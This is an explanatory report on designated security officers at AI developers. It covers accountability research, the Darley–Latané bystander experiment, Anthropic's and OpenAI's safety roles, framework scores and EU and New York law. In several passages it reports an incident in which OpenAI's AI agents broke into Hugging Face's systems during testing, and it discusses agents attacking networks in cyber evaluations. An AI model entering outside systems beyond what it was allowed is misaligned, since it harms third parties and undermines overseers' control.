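# Designated security officers at AI developers and their accountability for incidents

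## What a designated security officer is and why one is appointed

A designated security officer is a named person whom an organisation formally appoints to be accountable for its security. The officer has written duties and reports to the chief executive, the board or a regulator. The role long predates the AI industry. United States law, for instance, requires every federal agency to have a senior information security officer. Some companies that build large AI models now make similar appointments to establish who must act when a warning appears inside the company, and who is accountable if nobody does.

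The first sign of a security incident can come from almost anywhere. An engineer might notice that someone has used an access key from an unfamiliar country, a customer might report seeing a file that should have been private, or a researcher reading test logs might see a model doing something nobody asked for. Each of them could tell a manager or post in a chat channel, but they also have other work to do, and any of them may assume that someone closer to the problem already knows.

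### Answering for security

This report distinguishes between "responsible", "accountable" and "liable", which people often use interchangeably. A person is responsible for a task when doing it is their job. A person is accountable for an outcome when they have to explain it and answer for it, including the parts that other people did. A person or company is liable when the law exposes them to a penalty or to damages.

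Suppose a developer learns on Monday that a thief has an employee's password, and the account stays open until Friday. The engineer on duty was responsible for closing it. The head of security is accountable for the four-day delay and must explain it to the board, even though she never handled the account herself. The company may be liable to customers whose data leaked, and under some laws she may be liable too. An appointment letter that only makes someone "responsible for security" does not specify whether that person must do the work, answer for it to the board, or bear legal liability for it.

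Accountability also needs somebody to answer to. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a paper by psychologists, describes the ground rules of accountability as specifying "who must answer to whom for what". A company can appoint a security officer without specifying whom the officer answers to or for what.

Several existing posts overlap with the designated security officer, and people easily mistake one for another.

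| Role | What the holder does | Part in a security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information security officer (CISO) | Runs the programme that protects the company's systems and data | Usually oversees the response to an intrusion |
| Chief risk officer | Compares risks of every kind, financial and legal ones included, for the executives and the board | Weighs the incident against the company's other risks |
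| Officer in charge of a frontier safety framework | Oversees the developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models | Judges what the incident reveals about a model's dangers |
| Data protection officer | Monitors, independently, how the company handles personal data | Advises and checks, where personal data are involved |
| Incident commander | Directs the response to one incident while it lasts | Holds authority for hours or weeks, then gives it up |

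The chief information security officer (CISO) is the role closest to a designated security officer. Citicorp created the first post with that title in 1995, after a hacking incident, and gave it to Steven Katz. But a CISO is a designated security officer only if the company has put the duties in writing and fixed a line of reporting. Many executives run a security programme without written rules on what they must report, or to whom.

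Under European data protection law, a data protection officer takes no instructions on how to do the job, and the company may not dismiss the officer for doing it. To stay independent, the officer cannot also decide how the company handles data, because they would then be checking their own decisions. A developer that copies this model for security gets a good monitor but still lacks a person who must act. An incident commander has the authority to act, but is appointed only after somebody decides that there is an incident, and a warning can go unaddressed for a long time before that happens.

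### The incidents in question

A designated security officer at an AI developer faces some of the same incidents as one at a bank, such as intruders stealing customer data and employees leaking secrets. Other incidents are specific to AI developers. A thief may try to steal the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The developer's own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, may also enter other organizations' systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

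People in the field take most of this list seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks security priorities using input from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. It places systems for sharing information about incidents second in importance and tamper-resistant hardware for weights eighth. It also covers the vetting of staff with access to sensitive capabilities and the danger of AI agents attacking the infrastructure that hosts them. Some of its authors work for or founded companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest they disclose. The ranking is better evidence of what insiders worry about than of how often each problem occurs.

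When an agent attacks its own host, the security team can at least see the damage. An attack on another organization's network is harder to handle because of how developers divide up the work. In a cyber evaluation, which tests how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, the agent is supposed to attack. The researchers who run the test read its logs to score it, so a successful break-in looks like a good result until somebody checks whose computer it was. The security team watches mainly for outsiders coming in, but this traffic goes out from a company-owned machine with company-issued credentials. The safety team measures the model against the thresholds in the safety framework and may treat the episode primarily as data about capability.

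So each team has a decent reason to think another team is responsible for the incident, and the injured party is an outside company with no representative in the discussion. This gap can arise without carelessness, though developers organise themselves differently and some will have closed it.

### Many hands and slow bystanders

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the general difficulty "the problem of many hands". Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute to a government decision in so many ways that it becomes hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He thought the two usual answers, assigning responsibility by an official's place in the hierarchy or spreading it over the whole group, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's actions or failures to act helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted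 in ignorance or under compulsion.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuses that people in large organisations give. "Someone else would have done it" fails because if everyone in the chain used it, nobody would be responsible. "I didn't know" fails when the person should have known. An executive need not have foreseen which subordinate would skip which step, only that such mistakes were likely. But Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has assigned all the blame it fairly can, the individual faults still look small compared with the harm.

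Thompson argues that an organisation should appoint particular people in advance to watch over its structure and to change it, or press for change, where it is likely to fail. If they neglect that duty, "we will know whom to blame". He admits the irony of adding people to solve the problem of too many people sharing responsibility, but the new people have narrower and more exact duties. This is close to the case for a designated security officer, though Thompson's overseer looks after the design of the organisation, while a security officer usually has to deal with incidents as they happen as well. His argument fits best where the officer's written duties include finding and closing gaps between teams, such as the one around cyber evaluations.

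Thompson is mostly concerned with blame after the event. Diffusion of responsibility occurs during the event, when each person tends to act less because others could also act. The classic evidence is an experiment in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). The paper starts from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and a newspaper account in which 38 neighbours watched and none called the police. Later writers are more careful about that story (Barleben and O'Mahony, in *Bystander Effect*, say only that people thought the neighbours had heard her cries), but the experiment does not depend on it.

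Darley and Latané had 72 New York University students each sit alone in a small room and talk over an intercom about the strains of college life. Each student believed she was talking with one, two or five others, but every other voice was a recording. One of the voices, a young man's, mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters timed how long she took to leave the room and tell the assistant at the end of the corridor, and they ended the session after six minutes. They excluded the results of two students who saw through the set-up.

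| Other listeners the student believed in, besides the victim | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Time to report (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 |

Every student who believed she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening. No student who had waited three minutes reported it after that. The difference in speed between students who believed there were no other listeners and those who believed there was one was not statistically significant, but both groups differed significantly from those who believed there were four. Scores on personality scales, including one for accepting social responsibility, did not predict who would help.

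The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still undecided about helping, torn between shame at doing nothing and fear of overreacting or spoiling the experiment. An engineer who spots an odd connection halfway through an expensive test run may feel the same fear. The students also said that the other listeners had not affected what they did, but the timings contradict this. Staff could well give the same sincere but mistaken answer if an inquiry asks whether they left a warning for their colleagues to handle.

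The extra listeners delayed help for the victim more than they reduced his chance of getting it. If each of *n* listeners has reported by a given time with probability *P*, Darley and Latané give the chance that at least one has done so as 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Using the percentages in the table, the victim's chance of help by the time his voice cut out was 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five, so the number of listeners made practically no difference by then. At 45 seconds, however, a lone listener had helped in about half the cases, while by Darley and Latané's calculation a group of five had not helped at all. When an intruder is already inside a network, time may be most of what matters.

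The experiment's numbers hardly carry over to trained staff at an AI developer. The participants were students with no assigned roles who didn't know one another and faced a medical emergency for a few minutes, and two of the three conditions had only thirteen participants each. Staff have duty rotas and training, and they can ask each other what to do, which Darley and Latané thought might counteract the effect. Talking might also make things worse if everyone in a chat channel sees everyone else staying calm, but the experiment didn't test either possibility because its design ruled out talk. It also included too few people to settle whether people hang back when an expert is present. Only five women believed that the other listener was a premedical student with experience of emergency wards, and all five reported the seizure. The experiment supports a more modest claim, that decent people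 who take an emergency seriously can still act late when they share the duty to act with others.

### What a name is supposed to change

An AI developer appoints a security officer so that one person is responsible for handling security warnings. Employees who have a warning know whom to send it to. The officer must decide how to respond, even if the decision is to do nothing, and cannot assume that a colleague is handling it. Afterwards, the board or a regulator knows whom to question.

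The seizure experiment most strongly supports giving the officer a duty to decide, because that puts the officer in the position of a student who believed no one else was listening. It offers less support for having a single person to receive warnings. The students already had an assistant at the end of the corridor to tell, and every student who came out went straight to the assistant, but those who believed others were listening were still slow. Having someone to receive warnings does not ensure that witnesses report them, so a company also needs a rule that anyone who sees a warning sign reports it, even if five colleagues have seen it too.

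It also helps to know who is in command when things go wrong. Thompson recounts that when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, the people on board did not know who was in charge. He also shows that investigators learn less when they have no particular person to question. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame. Its report described failures to share information and pool analysis but did not identify who should have done so, so readers could not tell which offices to redesign.

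Another reason to appoint an officer is the hope that a person who expects to face questions will think harder beforehand. The evidence for this is mixed. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), examined when accountability weakens people's biases, when it has no effect and when it strengthens them. A later review by Hall (2015) cites their article for effects in both directions and adds drawbacks that others have found, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

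Most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017). He said accountability is more likely to help when people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision, respect their audience but do not know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Security officers will often work under the opposite conditions. An officer who reports to a chief executive with a public launch date knows which answer the chief executive would like. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment that tested a model of how people respond to being held accountable. According to the model, people who know their audience's views and have no commitments of their own shift towards those views, while people who don't know the audience's views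 criticise their own reasoning in advance. People already committed to a position put their effort into defending it. An officer is in this last group after an incident, so hard questions from the board may lead the officer to prepare a stronger defence instead of giving the better account the board wanted.

Most of this research took place in laboratories, but *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to stress either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to. Such a meeting is very different from dealing with a break-in, but the temptation to say what a known audience finds acceptable would presumably be stronger with a product launch at stake.

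What the officer answers for also matters. A board can judge outcomes (whether there was a breach) or process (whether the officer looked in the right places and asked the right people). *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for process alone, and better at sharing knowledge than those who answered for outcomes alone. Judging officers on both seems a sensible default for security too. But forecasters can collect results steadily, while an officer may go years between serious incidents, so a clean record over a short period could easily be luck.

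Saying that an officer "reports to the board" leaves much about the officer's accountability unspecified. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses intelligence analysts, whose work also consists largely of judging warnings, and lists some of the choices left open: whether the person questioning the analyst is a superior or a peer, whether the analyst knows that person's views before submitting the work, and whether the questioning is collaborative or adversarial. On Tetlock's conditions, an officer would do better to explain the reasons for a decision before making it, to directors who have not yet shown what they want to hear.

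### When the name absorbs the blame

The main objection to appointing a security officer is that a company can appoint someone to take the blame without giving them any control over what happens. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in accidents with automated systems. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

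Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, got it wrong and shut off the remaining pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline, meaning error by the operators. Elish writes that the operators knew something was wrong but had neither the information nor the authority to fix it.

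Elish writes about people at the controls (reactor crews, pilots, the safety driver in a self-driving car). A security officer is further from the controls, so applying her idea to the post extends it, but the extension seems fair. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, while little is known. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public heard about it almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped the blame. A break-in by an AI company's agents is likely to reach the news much faster, and if the company has a designated security officer, people can blame that officer from the first day.

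Defenders of the appointment reply that giving the post real powers would solve the problem. Thompson would agree. He wants overseers to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and well informed, so that they cannot plead ignorance. He recognises that these requirements conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from the colleagues overseers are supposed to watch. He also gives an example of a post without enough power. The 11 September commission recommended a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordinating the American agencies. The government created the post but never gave it the authority over budgets and staff that the work required.

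Formal authority may not be enough either. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation, which seems to give the match between blame and power that the defenders want. Elish considers that rule alongside the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring it. The two men at the controls made opposite movements, and the cockpit's design gave neither a way to feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The crew had all the formal authority they needed, and Elish judges that they also had enough information and time to recover. She points instead to flying skills that fade when the autopilot does most of the flying,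 and to the design of the cockpit, which left them poorly placed to act on what they knew.

A security officer who is accountable for an agent's break-in during a cyber evaluation needs practical ways to use her authority. These include being able to read the evaluation's network logs without asking the research team, to refuse the configuration beforehand, and to end the run once it has started. Someone must also be expected to wake her if the break-in happens at night. If none of this was in place, she can still explain the incident to the board, but she had no means of preventing it.

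## Who holds security responsibility at the main AI developers

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the CISO shares responsibility for security, broadly defined, with at least one other senior person, who handles dangers from the models themselves under the company's frontier safety framework. An agent's break-in during a test could concern both of them, so it matters what each one's written duties cover. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published frameworks, but they give much less detail than Anthropic about any individual's role.

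### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed from the start to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer and retained that commitment in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer at the time, held the post until October 2024. Anthropic announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, would succeed him.

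Both men had senior technical jobs at the company whose models the policy restricts. A chief executive can't easily ignore a co-founder, and a chief science officer presumably hears about problems early. But Thompson wanted overseers to be both well informed and independent, and someone who helps lead the research is not independent of it.

The October 2024 version expanded the officer's duties. At the same time, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four ways it had fallen short during the first year, on the page where it records changes to the policy. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. It replaced some of the specified tests of model autonomy without first changing the policy, which was ambiguous about whether it had to. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin the policy called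 for. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

Few companies would disclose that a test was three days late, and Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence that the policy made people check. But Anthropic assessed its own lapses, and it described them throughout as things "we" had done, so a reader can't tell what the officer knew or decided about them.

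In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic had made four smaller revisions to the policy by July. One, in April, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that works alongside the board. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings.

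Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July 8, makes the officer "responsible for the implementation of this policy" and lists six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it provides enough resources
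- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- deciding how to interpret the policy where its meaning is open

At Anthropic, one officer helps to write the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and hears complaints about breaches, so there is little doubt about whom to question if the company breaks the policy. But the officer could also have to judge a complaint about their own decision. Anthropic therefore lets employees report a possible breach anonymously to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, and prompt notice of any that the company substantiates and that involves a material safety risk.

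The officer's power to stop work is less clear. Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then together "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it, and tell the board and the trust afterwards. The board and the trust must also approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk competitors are already creating.

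An officer who refuses to sign can presumably hold up a release. But the policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or for who appoints or dismisses the officer. Anthropic must seek an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that the public version leaves out information that matters. The officer does not seem to need the chief executive's agreement to make that judgement.

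None of this gives the officer stop authority, the right to halt a run without first getting someone else's consent. The officer approves plans, but if a cyber evaluation goes wrong while running under an approved plan, the policy has no procedure for the officer, or an engineer acting for the officer, to end it.

A break-in by an AI agent may fall outside the officer's duties. Of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems carrying out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely, and one concerns automated research. None is about cyberattacks. Anthropic says it keeps the policy focused on catastrophic risks and deals with other obligations in separate documents. If an agent entered a stranger's network and did modest damage, the officer could reasonably conclude that nobody had broken the policy.

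### How the officer relates to Anthropic's CISO

The chief information security officer (CISO) is more likely to get that call. Jason Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first CISO. The Stack, a technology news site, later reported that the company had hired Vitaly Gudanets, formerly head of cybersecurity at Netflix, as CISO, and that Clinton had stayed on as his deputy.

Version 3.4 of the policy does not mention the CISO. *Jason Clinton*, a conference speaker biography from Databricks, credits Clinton with promoting the security organisation's work to uphold the policy and with ensuring that Anthropic has appropriate safeguards in place. This suggests that the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees a commitment that the CISO's staff largely have to fulfil. That arrangement would be natural, but a biography is weak evidence of how a company allocates authority.

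Anthropic's CISO appears to report to Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer, and not directly to the chief executive. When Anthropic announced Patil's appointment, it listed security among the functions he would oversee, along with product, computing infrastructure and data science. In October 2024 Anthropic also described plans, which it called non-binding, for an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes with the backing of its top executives.

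Anthropic may soon need to divide responsibilities more clearly between its CISO and its Responsible Scaling Officer. It plans to gather logs of all its critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems. An alert that a model is behaving oddly would be relevant to both officers. The policy does not specify who must act on it, and each could assume that the other had seen it, like the students in Darley and Latané's experiment.

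### Four offices at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the CISO protects the company's own systems. The Head of Preparedness was appointed to lead work on severe harms the models could cause. The Safety Advisory Group is an internal panel that works under the company's Preparedness Framework, and the Safety and Security Committee consists of directors.

OpenAI's framework gives its Safety Advisory Group a larger role than any individual. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's rule that the group reviews and approves the company's threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. Under the framework's April 2025 version, the group also recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.

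OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as its chair, and gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. However, the directors who hold this power learn of a problem only if someone inside the company briefs them.

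The post of Head of Preparedness at OpenAI has a less settled history. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a Preparedness team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then moved him to work on AI reasoning. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head, with base pay of up to $555,000. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, had the job.

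Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, wrote that the listed duties included ensuring that OpenAI develops and deploys its systems safely and prepares for the risks they pose. Altman wrote that Scandinaro would lead the company's efforts against severe risks and that he looked forward to "working with him very closely". That suggests Scandinaro will have access to the chief executive, but it does not establish a reporting line, and Altman did not mention any power to stop a release.

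OpenAI's Head of Preparedness has a different job from a chief security officer. Mint describes the task as reducing harms from AI, "including cybersecurity and mental health risks", and a chief security officer would not be expected to deal with mental health. Cybersecurity is one of three risk categories in the Preparedness Framework, along with biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement. All three concern what OpenAI's models might do or help people to do. Protecting the model weights is the CISO's work, so a theft of the weights would not in itself mean that the Head of Preparedness had failed.

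OpenAI's appointment of Dan Driscoll, a former United States Secretary of the Army, as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization in November 2026 created similar confusion. The headline on PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Ex-Army Secretary for Cybersecurity Counsel* (2026) could leave a reader thinking that he would help defend OpenAI. The duties OpenAI announced are advisory and mostly concern governments' needs. He is to advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, particularly among American allies.

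By then OpenAI had also changed who was in charge of safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

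OpenAI denied the Financial Times report about its preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first relayed the report, then added OpenAI's reply and conceded that her outlet should have asked for comment before publishing. A company spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

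The two sides disagree over whether a team survives but agree on how the work is divided. Senior staff each take a subject, and OpenAI says they all report to Jain, whom it had not previously named as the executive in charge. This helps establish who is accountable, though it is odd that it emerged from a dispute with a newspaper and not from the framework. In the statement, the spokesperson did not mention a Head of Preparedness, so it is unclear whether Scandinaro still held that post. The spokesperson also did not address Jain's authority to stop a training run, or what she and the CISO do when an incident concerns them both.

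### How twelve frameworks compare

Few developers other than Anthropic describe one accountable executive in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve developers for SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer.

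Each framework received a score between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A score of 25% means some evidence that the company has started to think about the matter, and 75% means substantial detail with minor gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of governance, another did the rest, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by importance.

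Anthropic scored 75% on the executive risk officer criterion. G42 (a developer based in Abu Dhabi), Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25%, for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The median was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored 0%. METR, however, found some commitment to accountability in all twelve policies. The two findings are compatible because METR looked for any intention to set up internal or external oversight, which a company can promise without creating an executive risk officer post.

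The table below puts the scores next to METR's findings on which policies include conditions for halting work.

| Company | Risk governance score | Overall score | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% | Development and deployment |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | Development and deployment |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% | Development and deployment |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% | Development and deployment |
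| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% | Development |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% | Deployment |
| Naver | 18% | 10% | Deployment |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | Deployment |
| Meta | 15% | 21% | Development and deployment |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% | Development and deployment |
| Magic | 10% | 11% | Development |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% | Neither |

Cohere ranks last on governance even though it mentions a role close to a risk officer. OpenAI ranks third, although it is not among the four companies that Stelling and colleagues highlight for such a role. A named officer is therefore neither sufficient for a good governance score nor necessary for a fairly good one. The score also covers audits, board oversight, transparency and risk culture, and committees can do some of that work.

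A company can set conditions for halting work without specifying who has the authority to halt it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use discretionary language about major steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. For an engineer who sees a worrying result, not knowing who can decide could matter more than the threshold itself.

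The scores measure published text. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may have stronger practices than it publishes, or may not keep the promises it publishes. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model report, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. They also did not judge whether a promised process would work well, so a company could earn a high mark for describing a risk officer whose advice is ignored. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that may bear on G42's second place on governance.

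Anthropic's scores are also out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and Anthropic has since issued five more versions. The current version still describes the officer's duties at some length, so a new assessment might well give a similar mark on that criterion, but the 75% applies only to version 2.2.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Microsoft is the only one of these four developers that Stelling and colleagues credit with a role close to an executive risk officer. Its score of 25% means the role's duties and powers are only loosely documented. However, Microsoft's framework does rate a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical risk, and the company uses these ratings in its decisions about safeguards and deployment.

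Meta makes one of the firmer promises to "stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the danger. The promise uses "we", so a board could hold Meta as a company to it, but it does not identify the employee who must give the order.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a framework that sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues gave the laboratory one of the lowest governance scores, noting its reliance on discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". This wording also doesn't identify who decides whether an update is necessary. The framework is the laboratory's own and doesn't describe who protects Google's corporate network.

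xAI introduces its framework as a set of thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version, released in August 2025, left out. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's policy but none for halting development, so even a clearly named officer would have had no written trigger for stopping a training run.

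### The posts side by side

The table below covers published duties and powers. Employment contracts and internal rules may say more.

| Company and post | Holder | Published duties | Reports to | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan, announced October 2024 | Six listed duties under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Not stated; shares decisions with the board and the trust | Approves relevant decisions; joint determination with the chief executive on Risk Reports |
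| Anthropic: CISO | Vitaly Gudanets | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Apparently the chief technology officer | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI: Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro, announced February 2026 | Safe development and deployment; preparing for severe risks | Not stated in the announcement | None announced |
| OpenAI: head of safety | Saachi Jain, named August 2026 | Oversees research leaders for three kinds of risk | Not stated by the spokesperson | None mentioned by the spokesperson |
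| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | A panel | Approves threat models; recommends safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends only |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Directors; Zico Kolter chair from 2024 | Oversees safety decisions | The board | Can delay a release |
| Microsoft: role close to a risk officer | A role, not a person | Mentioned without detail | Not described in detail | Conditions for halting; authority unclear |
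| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | No risk officer credited by Stelling and colleagues | Commitments made in the company's name | Not applicable | Conditions for halting (deployment only at xAI) |

Anthropic comes closest to having a designated security officer. The role has a named holder and written duties, but the officer is accountable for a policy on catastrophic risks, not for security as a whole. OpenAI has publicly named individuals, but under its framework a panel advises, the company's leadership decides and a committee of directors oversees them. Microsoft mentions a role. The promises quoted above from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI bind the company without identifying a person. If one of these three companies' agents entered an outsider's network, the outsider could learn from those passages that the company had made a commitment, but not who was responsible for keeping it.

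## What AI law requires of a named officer

Most AI-specific law places duties on the developer as a company and lets the developer decide who carries them out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a designated security officer, but signing it is voluntary. New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that required developers to designate senior people, then removed the clause in 2026. The laws are more exact about deadlines for reporting incidents, but they define an incident so narrowly that an AI agent could break into another company without triggering most of those deadlines.

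### Europe's four kinds of responsibility

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The code is voluntary, according to a statement by the chapter's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI laboratories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

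Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories must define who is responsible for the "systemic risks" of their models, which include cyberattacks and loss of control. The code divides the work into four parts and suggests who should do each:

- oversight, by a committee of the board or another independent body
- ownership of the risks, by executives who run research or product development
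- support and monitoring, by at least one executive who does not run research or product development
- assurance that the whole system is adequate, by someone such as a head of internal audit

The monitoring executive is the closest role to a designated security officer. The code lists "Chief Risk Officer" and "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework" as possible titles, but a signatory doesn't have to appoint one. A signatory that follows the suggested arrangement is presumed to have met its duty, and one with a different structure can argue that its own is suitable. The code doesn't specify whom the monitoring executive reports to. It names a recipient only for assurance, which goes to the board or a similar body.

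The code makes managing the response to serious incidents part of owning the risk, so after a break-in the executives who run research or products would be in charge, not the monitoring executive. They know the test best but also have the most to lose from an embarrassing account of it. Thompson requires an overseer to have both inside knowledge and independence, and the code in effect assigns these to different executives. That seems sensible for judging risks in advance, but during a break-in each executive could expect the other to act unless the company has also written down who acts first.

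Jared Kaplan is both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer. If the second job makes him responsible for research, he could own the risks under the suggested division of duties, but Anthropic would need somebody else to monitor them.

Signatories must also have their management bodies oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. This makes it less likely that someone will be appointed without the resources to do the job, but the chapter's provisions on responsibility do not give any of the four groups stop authority.

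### The clause that New York dropped

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a firmer rule. The version passed in 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a large developer to have a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model, and the protocol had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a similar duty.

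The New York clause made senior people responsible for compliance with the act, without specifying how many, to whom they would report or what they could stop. An earlier State Senate print of the bill would also have required an outside auditor to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment" of these people every year, so a company that appointed someone without real authority would have risked a bad audit. The same print would have protected employees who reported serious dangers, and it counted corporate officers as employees. Legislators kept the designation but removed the audit and the whistleblower section before they passed the bill.

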